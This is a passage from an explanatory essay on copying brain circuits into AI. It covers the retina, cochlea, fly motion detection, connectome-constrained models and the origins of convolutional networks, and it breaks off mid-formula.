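# Copying brain circuits into AI: which regions can serve as templates, and whether success with the senses predicts success with thought

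## What it means to copy a brain circuit

Brain-inspired artificial intelligence means building computer systems from ideas about nervous systems or measurements of them. It began in the 1940s, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts designed networks of idealised nerve cells that could compute logical functions. Much of modern AI descends from that work, as Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2017) describe in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*. Since then, engineers have borrowed a good deal from the circuits near the eyes and ears, but very little from the parts of the brain that support planning and reasoning.

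### Neurons and artificial networks

A neuron, or nerve cell, collects signals from other cells. When their combined effect is strong enough, it sends a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, down a long fibre. The fibre ends at synapses, the contact points where one neuron influences the next. At most synapses, the spike releases a chemical called a neurotransmitter, which binds to receptor molecules on the receiving cell. Depending on the chemical and the receptor, this either excites the receiving cell, making it more likely to spike, or inhibits it, making it less likely to spike. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, according to Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer*, and each has several thousand synapses.

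A circuit is a set of neurons whose connections let them do a particular job, such as detecting leftward motion. Some small patterns recur in many circuits. One is lateral inhibition, in which neighbouring neurons suppress one another, exaggerating the differences between them. According to Katharine Miller's summary of his review, the Stanford neurobiologist Liqun Luo compares neurons to letters, the recurring patterns to words, and larger arrangements of those patterns to sentences. A region is a larger area of the brain with its own typical cells and connections. Some regions of the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain, deal mainly with vision, hearing or movement, while others, called association cortex, combine information from many sources.

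An artificial neural network is a program made of simple units that share the neuron's bare outline. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function *f*:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, and b is a constant that shifts the unit's threshold. A weight acts roughly like a synapse, with positive values for excitation and negative ones for inhibition. To find good weights, a training program compares the network's output with the desired output, adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this over many examples. The program usually calculates these adjustments by backpropagation, which passes error signals backwards through the network. Etter (2025), in *The brain as a blueprint*, calls such methods biologically implausible and adds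 that the exact rule by which real synapses change remains unknown.

A network's architecture, which an engineer fixes before training, sets how many units there are and which may connect to which. A convolutional network, long the standard architecture for images, applies the same small filters at every position of an image, so a filter that detects vertical edges in one corner detects them everywhere. A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, processes sequences such as the words of a sentence. It updates each element using information from the others, and it uses learned weights to compute how much each one contributes.

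### Three things that go by one name

People use "brain-inspired" for at least three activities. Suppose an engineer wants to reproduce a mechanical cash register. She could measure every gear and lever and put identical parts in the same positions. The equivalent for a brain is copying the wiring, which means using the measured connections between neurons as the connections of an artificial network. She could instead work out that the machine adds prices and write a few lines of code that add prices. This is copying the computation, which means reproducing what a circuit calculates with whatever parts are convenient. Or she could take only the idea that a machine can keep a running total and use it to invent the spreadsheet. This is loose inspiration, which takes one general idea from biology and ignores or contradicts the rest, so the result isn't a copy.

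All three exist in practice. Schons describes how a Berkeley group copied wiring in 2024, using the measured connections of the fruit fly's brain to model its feeding. Convolutional networks are closer to copied computation. Hassabis and colleagues trace the networks' filtering and pooling steps to David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's recordings from single cells in the visual cortex. Dropout, a training technique that uses only a random subset of units for each example, is loosely inspired by the brain. Its inventors borrowed only the idea that real neurons fire with some randomness.

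The attention mechanism of transformers is harder to match to a brain process, and two surveys disagree about which one it resembles. *Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025) traces it to attention in the human visual system. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) compare it to the way surrounding context alters the response of cortical cells, but concede that the transformer's version is "rather abstract". This disagreement suggests that the link is probably loose. Transformer attention also works differently from visual attention in primates, which Hassabis and colleagues describe as moving from place to place and taking in one region at a time, whereas a transformer weighs many elements of its sequence at once. Fellous and colleagues also note that language models make little use of feedback and split their input into discrete tokens, whereas brains work continuously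 in space and time.

Most of what AI has taken from the brain is of this loose kind. *More than MACs* (2025), a survey of brain-like hardware, notes that some advances in the field drew explicitly on biology, while many others came from mathematics or trial and error. In the National Academies' workshop proceedings, *Exploring the Bidirectional Relationship Between Artificial Intelligence and Neuroscience* (2024), the researcher Ankit Patel says that the specific wiring patterns neuroscientists have found rarely appear in AI. He suspects this is because AI never faced the same evolutionary and physical constraints. Luo complains that AI researchers, in his metaphor, go straight from letters to whole articles.

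How much we should credit biology for a success depends on which kind of copying produced it. If a network with a fly's measured connections outperforms one with scrambled connections, the fly's wiring has contributed something. A transformer's ability to write good prose, however, is very weak evidence that studying visual attention is useful.

### Marr's three levels

The cash register example comes from David Marr, who used it to make a different point. Marr was a neuroscientist who moved to MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory to find out what makes seeing difficult. In his book *Vision* (1982), he argued that completely understanding an information-processing machine requires understanding it at three levels.

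The top level is the computational theory, which covers what the machine computes and why that is the right thing to compute. A cash register adds, and Marr derives this from rules that any shopper would accept. Buying nothing costs nothing. The total doesn't depend on the order of the goods or on whether the shopper splits them into two piles and pays for each. Returning an item cancels its price. Together, these rules define addition. The middle level is the representation and the algorithm, meaning the form in which the machine holds its numbers and the steps by which it combines them. It might use decimal digits and carry from right to left, or it might work in binary. The bottom level is the hardware, which can differ entirely even when the algorithm is the same, as it may for an electronic cash register and a child with a pencil.

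Marr's three levels are levels of analysis, as Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) stress, and differ from levels of organisation such as neuron, circuit and region. All three of his questions apply to a single circuit. Marr himself had earlier counted four levels in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, written with Poggio.

Each kind of copying requires different knowledge. Copying the wiring requires detailed knowledge of the hardware level and, in principle, nothing more, since a machinist could duplicate the register without learning that it adds. Copying the computation requires knowledge of the top level, and also of the middle level if the aim is to use the brain's own procedure rather than any procedure that gives the same answers. Loose inspiration can start from a fragment of any level. Hassabis and colleagues say that AI builders want the top two levels. They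 contrast this with the Blue Brain Project, which set out to simulate brain tissue in close detail, and with neuromorphic engineering, the design of chips that imitate neurons.

Work on stereo vision shows that the algorithm can change while the theory of the task, the level above it, stays the same. The brain recovers depth by matching the slightly different images in the two eyes, and Marr and Poggio wrote an algorithm for the matching. Experiments on human perception then persuaded them that the brain uses a different one, so they wrote a second algorithm without changing their theory of the task. The difference would not matter to someone who only wanted a depth sensor, but a claim to have copied the brain's method depends on having the right algorithm.

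Marr gave priority to the computational level. Studying perception through neurons alone, he wrote, is like studying bird flight through feathers alone, because feathers make sense only to someone who knows aerodynamics. Pillow (2024) objects that this gives the computational level too much weight, while Máté Lengyel, his opponent in a published debate, defends the scheme in *Marr's three levels of analysis are useful as a framework for neuroscience*. Pillow's objection has some merit when the goal is to copy a circuit, because hardware limits which algorithms are practical. Marr himself noted that brains can form many connections easily because their fibres grow in three dimensions, so they can use massively parallel procedures that suit conventional computers badly. An engineer who copies such a procedure may end up with a program that is slow and needs a lot of computing power.

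### What a connectome contains and omits

Anatomy belongs mainly to Marr's bottom level. The most complete anatomical description available is the connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which in a nervous system or a piece of one. To make one, researchers chemically preserve a dead brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, photograph the slices with an electron microscope, and trace each neuron from slice to slice with software and a lot of human correction.

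The result is a large table. The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* describes the fruit fly's version, which has one row and one column for every neuron. Each entry is a number for how strongly that pair connects, usually based on a count of the synapses between them. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) maps 139,255 fly neurons and 54.5 million synapses, so fewer than three in every thousand entries can be nonzero. That sparseness is valuable because it rules out nearly all the circuits one might have imagined.

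However, a good deal is missing. A count of contacts is only a rough guide to the strength of a connection. In the worm *C. elegans*, the touch-sensing neurons of the tail make 31 synapses onto 11 classes of cell. Researchers killed cells with a laser to find which ones the worm needs to escape a tail touch. Only one of the 11 classes proved essential, and it receives just four of the 31 synapses, so nobody could have identified it from the counts.

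Wiring maps also often don't show whether a synapse is excitatory or inhibitory. This sign depends on the neurotransmitter and the receptor, and electron microscopy captures very little about either, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025). For the fly, modellers infer the sign from software predictions of each neuron's transmitter, which is often good enough but isn't a direct measurement. The fly maps also leave out electrical synapses, where current passes directly between cells. The neuroscientist Eve Marder told The Transmitter that a map without them can miss many parallel routes through a circuit.

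A wiring table also omits the dynamics of each cell. Ion channels, the proteins that let current through a cell's membrane, determine whether a neuron responds to a steady input with a steady train of spikes, a burst or a single spike. Electron microscopy reveals little about how these channels are distributed. The table also leaves out chemical modulation. Substances such as dopamine and serotonin drift beyond the synapse and change how cells fire and how strongly they affect each other, for seconds or for hours, so one set of connections can produce several different patterns of activity. Finally, a connectome shows a dead brain at a single moment, so it contains some of the results of learning but not the rules by which the brain learned.

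In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar tested how much these gaps matter using artificial networks, where every answer can be checked. They trained a "student" network to reproduce the activity of a "teacher" network that stood for the brain. The two had identical connections, but the properties of their cells and synapses differed. The shared connectome was often not enough to determine the dynamics, although recordings from a small number of neurons helped a great deal. In real flies, Thomas Clandinin and Timothy Currier found that cell types with partly similar connections in the visual system did not necessarily respond alike, according to The Transmitter. Litwin-Kumar and Turaga (2019) had already warned in *Constraining computational models using electron microscopy wiring diagrams* that even a "complete" connectome leaves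 many of a model's parameters unknown. Anyone who copies wiring must therefore fill in the rest through further measurement, guesswork or training.

### When a circuit is understood well enough to copy

A template, in the engineer's sense, is a brain circuit that people know well enough to build an artificial version from the description. A reasonable working test has four parts:

1. Researchers know the circuit's inputs, and preferably can control them.
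2. They can state its function precisely enough for someone else to check whether a machine performs it.
3. A model of the circuit predicts its responses to new inputs, ones that played no part in fitting the model.
4. A version built from the description does the job.

Known inputs come first because the rest is hard to establish without them. An experimenter can choose exactly what picture falls on an eye, but a circuit deep in the brain takes its input from the activity of thousands of other neurons, most of which nobody is recording.

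Marr's shopping rules give a precise statement of the cash register's function, but a precise statement can still be wrong. Marr once proposed how neurons in the retina might separate the colour of a surface from the colour of the light falling on it, and in *Vision* he withdrew the proposal as a wrong account of the retina. To guard against such errors, researchers can test whether a model predicts how neurons respond to new inputs. The inputs have to be new because a model with enough adjustable parameters can fit almost any set of old recordings. Neuroscientists often score the predictions by variance explained, the share of the variation in a neuron's responses that the model predicts, from 0 to 100 percent. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend the same test for models of whole brains, and they also recommend putting the model in a simulated or robotic body and comparing its behaviour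 with the animal's.

A system that does the same job as a brain circuit is not necessarily a copy of it. Zanichelli and colleagues imagine a language model trained on one person's diary. It might imitate the writer convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably invent one. They call such a system a simulation, because it matches outputs without the inner causes, and reserve "emulation" for a model that reproduces the causes as well. Copying a circuit's computation does not require emulation, since the copy can be built from different parts, but its design has to come from knowledge of the circuit. Language models do much of what people do with language, but nobody built them from a description of the brain's language regions, so their success does not make those regions templates.

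A circuit can meet the listed criteria without a connectome, and having a connectome doesn't guarantee that it will. The worm's wiring has been available since 1986, but Schons still finds no great computational model of the animal.

Which brain systems can serve as templates for AI? If most of them are within a few synapses of the sense organs, is success in copying them any evidence about whether copying would work for cognitive tasks such as reasoning, planning, language and arithmetic, where current sensory input doesn't determine the solution?

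## Circuits next to the senses: the retina, the cochlea and the fly's motion detector

The best candidates for templates are circuits that take their input straight from a sense organ. Engineers have built working versions of three: the retina at the back of the eye, the cochlea in the inner ear, and the fruit fly's motion-detection circuit. They copied the computation in all three cases, but copied the wiring only for the fly.

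### The retina

Photoreceptors are cells that turn light into a voltage. A human eye has roughly 100 million of them, but the optic nerve has only about a million fibres, so the retina has to discard most of the detail and keeps mainly differences in light.

Photoreceptors pass their signals to bipolar cells. Horizontal cells, which spread sideways, gather signals from a wide neighbourhood and inhibit the photoreceptors in the middle of it. A bipolar cell's voltage therefore depends on how much brighter or darker one small patch is than its surroundings, which is lateral inhibition at work. A neuron's receptive field is the part of the world, and the pattern in it, that makes the neuron respond. Here it has a centre and a surround with opposite effects, and the standard description subtracts a wide bell curve from a narrow one:

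D(r) = (k₁ / 2πσ₁²) · exp(−r² / 2σ₁²) − (k₂ / 2πσ₂²) · exp(−r² / 2σ₂²)

D(r) is the weight given to light at distance r from the middle of the receptive field. The centre and surround have widths σ₁ and σ₂, where σ₂ > σ₁, and strengths k₁ and k₂. The cell's response is the sum of the light at every point multiplied by its weight. If k₁ equals k₂, uniform light produces a response of zero, however bright it is.

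A crude one-dimensional version shows the effect. Each cell outputs its own light level minus the average of its two neighbours' levels. If the levels along a row are 10, 10, 10, 20, 20, 20, the four middle cells output 0, −5, +5 and 0, so the output is nonzero only at the edge, where the light level changes.

A neuron can't fire a negative number of spikes, so the retina uses separate channels for positive and negative differences in brightness. ON bipolar cells respond when the centre is brighter than the surround, and OFF bipolar cells respond when it is darker. Both kinds receive the same neurotransmitter from the same photoreceptors, but ON cells have a different type of receptor, which inverts the signal. Up to this point, the cells mostly signal with smoothly varying voltages. Ganglion cells, the last stage, convert these signals into spikes and send them along the optic nerve.

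The retina compares across time too. It responds to relative changes in brightness and largely ignores the absolute level, as *Bio-Inspired Strategies Are Adaptable to Sensors Manufactured on the Moon* explains. Objects fade from view if the eyeball is held perfectly still, but tiny involuntary eye movements normally prevent this.

All of this is well enough established that the roboticist Hans Moravec used the retina to estimate the computing power of the whole brain, but it covers only part of what the retina does. A mouse has around 40 types of ganglion cell, some of which respond only to motion in one direction, and the formula above describes the simplest of them. It predicts responses to spots and stripes well, but is less accurate for natural scenes.

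### From the silicon retina to the event camera

In the 1980s Carver Mead and Misha Mahowald, at the California Institute of Technology, built a chip that made this comparison. Each pixel had a light sensor whose voltage rose with the logarithm of the brightness, so equal ratios of light gave equal voltage steps. A grid of resistors linked the pixels and did the job of the horizontal cells. Its voltage at any point settled to an average of the surrounding pixels, with the nearest counting most. An amplifier then subtracted the grid's voltage from the pixel's, using the physics of the circuit instead of a program.

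Today's event cameras descend from that chip, though they keep a different part of the retina. A typical pixel remembers the brightness at its last signal and compares the present brightness I with it. It sends an ON event when

log I(now) − log I(last event) > θ

and an OFF event when the difference falls below −θ. With θ = 0.2 and natural logarithms, that means a patch that has become about 22 percent brighter or 18 percent darker. Each event consists of a position, a time and a sign. Every pixel works independently, as *Field Tracking of Insects Using a Stereoscopic Event-Based Camera Setup* (2026) describes, so the commercial design has kept the retina's ON and OFF channels and its sensitivity to change and dropped the centre-surround comparison that made the silicon retina a retina.

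Event cameras are useful where things move fast and power is limited. They resolve time to about a microsecond and produce almost no data from a still scene. The insect-tracking project uses a pair of them to follow honeybees near a hive entrance, where ordinary camera traps produce blurred images.

Small drones are another use. According to DroneXL's *Researchers Develop Revolutionary Drone* (2024), researchers at Delft University of Technology flew one with an event camera and a spiking neural network running on Intel's Loihi chip. The units in such a network exchange brief pulses, as neurons do. Neuroscience News' *Neuromorphic AI Powers Efficient, Autonomous Drone Flight* reports that the network processed data up to 64 times faster on Loihi than on a graphics chip and used a third of the energy.

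Jiang, Zhou and Fang (2026), in *Towards bio-inspired visual navigation*, applied a spiking system to obstacle avoidance. In simulation it reached its target in 139 of 144 flights, the same number as a version with conventional networks. On a real drone it succeeded in seven of ten indoor trials and nine of ten outdoors. The part that chose the route ran on a Loihi chip and used about 12 percent of the power of its conventional counterpart on an Nvidia board. Some of that saving comes from the chip rather than from anything biological. The chip stayed on the ground and exchanged data with the drone by radio, while the part that interpreted the camera's events ran as a simulation on an ordinary processor.

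The drone failed more often at low speed, because distant objects then set off few events and its depth estimates got worse. The design inherits this limitation from biology, since an eye that can't move has much the same problem.

### The cochlea

Sound enters the cochlea as pressure waves in fluid, and the waves shake a strip of tissue called the basilar membrane, about 35 millimetres long in humans. The membrane is narrow and stiff at the entrance and wide and floppy at the far end, so each frequency shakes one place most. A formula that Donald Greenwood fitted to the human ear gives the frequency in hertz at a fraction x of the way from the far end:

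f = 165.4 · (10^(2.1x) − 0.88)

That comes to about 20 Hz at x = 0, 1,700 Hz at the midpoint and 20,700 Hz at the entrance. Hair cells along the membrane turn its vibrations into signals in the auditory nerve. They respond mainly when bent in one direction, which cuts off half of each cycle. Other hair cells push back on the membrane, amplifying faint sounds much more than loud ones.

An engineer would recognise most of this as a filter bank, a set of filters that each pass one band of frequencies. Lyon (1978) drew on physiology, physics and the psychology of hearing to design one that could run on a custom chip and serve speech recognisers. *Method and apparatus for simulating aural response information*, a patent filing for speech analysis, models the membrane with a chain of simple filters, the hair cells with a step that removes the negative half of each wave, and the compression of loud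 sounds with automatic gain control. Audience, a company that sold such a system, replaced the usual frequency analysis with what it called the Fast Cochlea Transform. Standard systems often update their analysis every 10 milliseconds. According to the National Academies' *Commercializing Auditory Neuroscience*, Audience's system updated with every audio sample, which let it pick out the separate pulses of a speaker's vocal cords and so group the sounds that belong to one voice.

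Ruedi Stoop's group also reproduced the cochlea's amplification. The group's equations took three or four hours to run, so in 2004 it built a simpler version from parts bought at an electronics shop. Stoop told Inside Science that no one could tell which results came from the device and which from biology. The device's units are amplifiers set just below the point where they would oscillate on their own. For a tone at its own frequency, such an amplifier's output grows roughly as the cube root of the input. A thousandfold stronger vibration therefore produces only about a tenfold stronger response, which lets the ear handle both a whisper and a drill.

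The most demanding test of the filter-bank model is the cochlear implant, which replaces the hair cells of a deaf person. A processor splits the sound from a microphone into frequency bands and tracks the loudness of each. It then sends current pulses to between 12 and 22 electrodes along the cochlea, with high frequencies going to those nearest the entrance, where the nerve fibers normally carry high frequencies. Surgeons had implanted about a million of these devices by 2022, and many users can hold a telephone conversation.

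### Hanson's argument that signal processors can be replaced

The economist Robin Hanson drew a general lesson from these implants in a blog post called "Signal Processors Decouple", written when about 200,000 people had one. He argued that a signal processor is useless unless it keeps its signals separate from the other physical activity around it, so the quantities that matter are a tiny fraction of everything going on in the tissue. Anyone who can identify those quantities and work out how inputs map to outputs, he reasoned, can build a replacement without simulating the tissue. Hanson applied this to the whole brain. People keep functioning after a knock on the head or a moderate dose of a drug, which he took as a sign that the brain's signals are well insulated from its chemistry. He conceded that nobody knows how many signal quantities a brain has.

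The argument is convincing for the cochlea. A couple of dozen electrodes replace the roughly 3,500 hair cells that send sound signals to the brain, and implant users can still understand speech. This works partly because speech remains understandable with little detail. People with normal hearing can follow it in a quiet room when engineers reduce it to about four frequency bands. Implant users find music and crowded restaurants much harder. New users also typically need months to learn to understand what they hear, so an intact brain is compensating for a poor copy of the cochlea.

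Hanson expected artificial eyes to settle the matter soon, but their development has gone less smoothly. Second Sight's Argus II, which American regulators approved in 2013, stimulated the retina through 60 electrodes and let users see coarse patterns of light. One difficulty is that an electrode excites ON and OFF cells together, so the brain receives signals that the same spot is both brighter and darker than its surroundings. Knowing the mapping doesn't help much if the device can't deliver the right signal to the right cell. A newer implant, PRIMA, replaces dead photoreceptors and relies on the surviving retina to separate the ON and OFF signals. In a 2025 trial, most participants could read letters with it.

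Hanson's argument is weaker for circuits away from the sense organs. The cochlea's output depends on the last fraction of a second of sound, so an experimenter can play tones and record the output. A person's answer to a question depends on decades of experience, and no experimenter can test all the possible inputs. Even a number that is "few compared with the number of molecules" may be enormous. Hanson's reasoning gives grounds for thinking that a compact description of any brain circuit exists, but it doesn't provide a way to find one.

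### The fly's motion detector

A photoreceptor can't detect motion, because it sees only one point. In 1956 Bernhard Hassenstein and Werner Reichardt, who had studied how beetles turn to follow moving patterns, proposed the smallest circuit that could. It has two receptors, A and B, side by side. The circuit delays A's signal by a time τ and multiplies it by B's present signal, does the same the other way round, and subtracts:

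R(t) = A(t − τ) · B(t) − B(t − τ) · A(t)

Take a delay of 40 milliseconds and an edge that needs 40 milliseconds to travel from one receptor to the other. Each receptor gives a brief pulse of size 1 when the edge passes, and 0 otherwise. When the edge reaches the second receptor, the sum looks like this:

| Direction of edge | A, 40 ms ago | B, now | B, 40 ms ago | A, now | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
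| From A to B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1·1 − 0·0 = +1 |
| From B to A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0·0 − 1·1 = −1 |

The sign of the output gives the direction of motion, but its size is a poor guide to speed. If the edge took 80 milliseconds to travel between the two inputs, the delayed pulse would end before the other pulse arrived, and the output would be zero. A real circuit spreads each pulse over time, so its response would only shrink. The size also depends on contrast, since doubling both pulses quadruples their product.

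The formula also predicts an illusion. Suppose the pattern flips from bright to dark as it moves from A to B, so that A gives +1 and B gives −1. The product is then −1, which signals motion in the opposite direction. Humans, macaques and flies are all subject to this illusion, called reverse-phi (Garcia-Duran, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model*). A fly that sees such a pattern turns against the true motion.

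Two families of neurons in the fly's optic lobe, the part of its brain behind each eye, carry out the comparison. T4 cells respond to moving bright edges and T5 cells to moving dark ones, so the fly has ON and OFF channels, as the retina does. Each family has four subtypes, one for each direction of motion (up, down, left and right).

The cells don't follow the 1956 model exactly. A T4 cell that prefers upward motion gets fast excitation from the middle of its receptive field and slower inhibition from the upper side. An edge moving up excites the cell before the inhibition builds, while an edge moving down triggers the inhibition first, so the two signals arrive together and cancel. Voltage recordings show this suppression of motion in the opposite direction, but not the extra boost for the preferred direction that multiplying the two signals would give. Copying the fly's algorithm therefore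 requires knowing which cells inhibit which, and how fast.

### A model built from the fly's wiring

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues asked whether the wiring could supply that knowledge. They combined two electron-microscope reconstructions of parts of the optic lobe into one local map of 64 cell types. The fly's eye is made of repeating columns, so they copied the map across 721 of them, which gave 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections. Zanichelli and colleagues compare the arrangement to a convolutional network, which is a close match because every column uses the same weights.

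The model of each neuron is very simple. It has no spikes, and its voltage V follows

τ · dV/dt = −V + Σ w · f(Vⱼ) + V_rest + input

where τ sets how sluggish the cell is, V_rest is its resting voltage, and f passes on another cell's voltage Vⱼ only above a threshold. Each weight w is a sign times a count of synapses times a scale factor. The counts came from the connectome and the signs from studies of which transmitters and receptors the cells produce. That left 734 unknown numbers: a τ and a resting voltage for each cell type, plus one scale factor for each pair of connected types. Without the wiring there would have been well over a million.

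To find the unknowns, the team trained the network on a task that the circuit probably performs. They fed it clips from the animated film *Sintel* and adjusted the 734 numbers by backpropagation until a small decoder could determine how every part of the image was moving. The decoder received only the neurons' activity at a single instant, so the simulated fly neurons had to detect the motion. The team trained 50 such models from different starting points, without using any recordings from a fly's neurons.

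They then compared the models' activity with results from 26 earlier studies. Experimenters had established whether each of 32 cell types prefers light or dark, and the typical prediction across the models was correct for all 32. As in the fly, T4 cells were selective for the direction of moving bright edges and T5 cells for the direction of moving dark edges, while the cells that provide their input were not direction-selective. The models also reproduced the delayed inhibition of T4. However, the response of Tm4, an input to T5, to a brief flash had the wrong sign. The results also suggest that a cell type called TmY3 detects motion by a separate route, which experimenters can now check. The team produced more than 450 pages of such predictions, according to *Researchers combine the power of AI and the connectome* (2024), from the Janelia Research Campus, where some of the team work.

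The model needed both the wiring and training on the task to make good predictions. Jakob Macke, one of the senior researchers, told WRVO (2024) that a connectome shows how information could flow from one cell to another, but not which route it takes. When Lappalainen and colleagues kept the wiring but set the unknown parameters at random, the models still got light and dark mostly right but did badly on direction. Predictions were also poor when they trained the models for the task but specified only which cell types connect, without the detailed pattern. Whether synapses were excitatory or inhibitory mattered most for light and dark. The cell-by-cell pattern was enough to make T4 and T5 cells selective for direction, but the models also needed the synapse counts to get the direction right.

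Sparse wiring helped because it leaves fewer ways for a network to perform its task. The team tested this on artificial networks that classify handwritten digits, treating some as "brains" and rebuilding them from their wiring and their task. When each "brain" had only 10 percent of the possible connections, the activity of its neurons correlated at 0.85 with that of their counterparts in the rebuilt network. At 80 percent, the correlation fell to 0.38. When the team also used rough estimates of connection strength, the correlation stayed above 0.9 at every density. The fly model lies between having wiring alone and having wiring with estimated strengths, because synapse counts give relative strengths within a pair of cell types but not absolute ones.

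Even so, the constraints left some ambiguity. In some models, the T4 subtype that should prefer upward motion preferred downward motion, and these models' error on the task was less than half a percent higher. Two input cells had swapped roles in them. A single recording from a real fly is enough to rule these models out, and such a recording is easy to get in this circuit.

"Without measurements of neural activity" accurately describes the training, but it slightly overstates how much came from the connectome alone. The team knew what to train for because other people had spent decades recording from these cells. The same method would be hard to apply to a region whose function nobody can state.

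### Later tests, and flying robots

The film clips were labelled with the true motion at every point, and Toyoda (2025) objected in *Connectome Constrained Unsupervised Learning* that flies never receive such labels. Toyoda instead uses the wiring of the whole right optic lobe and trains the network to reconstruct its own visual input. The 2024 model is also limited in coverage. It includes 64 types of neuron, while the optic lobe has 227 types of intrinsic neuron, according to *From the Drosophila Visual Connectome to General-Purpose Computer Vision* (2026).

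Dhawan (2026), in *FlyHack*, ran harder tests on the 50 released models. Depending on the speed of a fine striped pattern, between 14 and 46 of them showed reverse-phi by reversing their answer. But ordinary convolutional networks trained on the same task also reversed, so the illusion isn't evidence that the fly's wiring does anything special. Real flies also turn in response to a stationary pattern of repeated gradual rises and sharp drops in brightness. Dhawan predicted that at least 35 of the 50 models would share this illusion in both orientations of the pattern, but none did. Dhawan also cites a 2026 study by Karaneen and colleagues that retrained the models and found that good performance on the task doesn't reliably identify those with realistic neurons, though Lappalainen and colleagues had hoped it might.

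The fly model is weak at computer vision. In Dhawan's figures for the ten best models, the error in estimating motion was only about 6 percent lower than that of a program that always predicts no motion. The reduction was 9 percent for a convolutional network with the same number of parameters and 15 percent for a much larger one, even though the fly models had probably been trained on many of the test clips.

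Garcia-Duran and colleagues found that efficiency was a better argument for the fly network. They combined two of the released models so that all eight T4 and T5 subtypes preferred the correct direction, then trained a classifier on those cells to judge whether an approaching object would hit the viewer. The fly network needed up to 100,000 times fewer arithmetic operations than RAFT, a standard program for estimating motion, and withstood flicker, fog and noise well for that amount of computing. However, a control with as many connections but without the fly's exact wiring held up even better on almost every test. *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026) shows that whether real fly wiring beats shuffled wiring depends on how the experimenter shuffles it and sets the starting weights.

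The same team then searched for surface textures that would make the classifier miss a collision. The textures they found worked like reverse-phi, by flipping the sign of the Hassenstein-Reichardt correlation between neighbouring points. Next they designed textures using only the formula, and these also made the classifier miss collisions. An equation from 1956 was enough to find textures that defeat a model with 45,669 neurons, which is good evidence that people understand what this circuit computes.

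Robots have mostly borrowed the cue that the fly's circuit extracts and left the circuit behind. For an animal or a drone moving at speed v, an object at distance d and at an angle θ from the direction of travel drifts across the view at

ω = (v / d) · sin θ

To an insect or drone flying at 2 metres per second, a tree trunk directly to one side appears to move at about 115 degrees per second if it is 1 metre away and 29 if it is 4 metres away. This apparent motion, called optic flow, is the main information that flying insects use to avoid obstacles, according to *Finding the gap*. Sensing it doesn't require a second eye or a range finder. The quadrotor in *Autonomous FPV Flight with Translational Optical Flow and Uncertainty Mask* (2026) used optic flow to fly through sparse forest at up to 11.79 metres per second. Other groups copy a locust neuron that detects approaching objects. The neuron's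 excitation grows with the speed at which an object's image expands, and its inhibition grows with the image's size, so its firing rises, peaks and falls as a collision nears, as *Recent Advances in Artificial Sensory Neurons* explains. Yue and Fu (2025) review versions that steer palm-sized wheeled robots and small quadcopters away from collisions.

Attempts to steer with the fly's actual wiring are at an earlier stage, and they use the whole brain instead of the motion circuit. Wang and Chen (2026), in *FLYNN*, trained a network wired like the fly's brain to navigate by sight in a simulator. It did about as well as conventional networks of similar size, and it kept working when they cut off its vision entirely, while the others mostly failed. In September 2026 a hobbyist posted a video of a real miniature drone that rises, hovers or sinks in response to hand gestures, using a simulation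 of 166,700 fly neurons to turn the camera's picture into thrust. Antipov (2026), in *Мухе дали камеру и четыре мотора. Получился летающий нейроконтроллер*, points out that nobody has independently checked the set-up, and that a human chose which neurons receive the picture and how their activity controls the propellers.

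## Visual cortex and the convolutional network

The optic nerve carries the retina's output to the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay deep in the brain. This relay passes it on to the primary visual cortex, or V1, at the back of the head. Research on V1 led to the convolutional network, the most cited case of AI copying the brain. Convolutional networks dominated image recognition for most of the 2010s, before transformers took over much of the field.

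### From cat neurons to a digit reader

In the late 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel placed fine electrodes in V1 of anaesthetised cats and projected shapes onto a screen. Most neurons responded weakly to the round spots that suit retinal cells. They responded strongly to bars and edges, but only at an angle that differed from neuron to neuron. In what Hubel and Wiesel called simple cells, the receptive field consists of parallel strips, some where light excites the cell and some where light inhibits it. The cell fires when a bar falls exactly on an excitatory strip, but not when the bar is a little to one side. Complex cells also respond best to one orientation, but they keep firing as the bar moves within the receptive field.

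In 1962 Hubel and Wiesel proposed wiring that would explain both types of cell. A simple cell collects signals from several relay cells whose round receptive fields lie in a row. A bar along the row excites all of them at once, which makes the simple cell selective for that orientation. A complex cell collects signals from several simple cells that prefer the same orientation at slightly different positions. It fires when any of them fires, so it is less selective about where the bar appears.

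Kunihiko Fukushima turned this scheme into a program, the neocognitron, in 1980. It alternates layers of S-units, named after simple cells, with layers of C-units, named after complex cells. Each S-unit takes a weighted sum over a small patch of the layer below and outputs zero if the sum is negative, and each C-unit pools the outputs of neighbouring S-units (*Is early vision like a convolutional neural net?*, xcorr neuroscience blog, 2021). Fukushima stacked several such pairs of layers, so later units respond to larger and more complicated patterns. He also arranged the S-units in sheets, in which every unit has the same weights but covers a different patch.

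The neocognitron learned by its own rule, without labelled examples. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained a similar network by backpropagation to read handwritten digits from American postcodes. It had 64,660 connections but only 9,760 adjustable numbers, because many connections shared a weight. It misread about 5 percent of digits outside its training set. In 2012 a much larger descendant, AlexNet, won a competition based on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, by a wide margin. Most computer-vision researchers soon switched to convolutional networks.

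### What weight sharing saves, and where it came from

For a 5 by 5 filter, a convolutional layer calculates

y(i, j) = f(b + Σᵤ Σᵥ w(u, v) · x(i + u, j + v))

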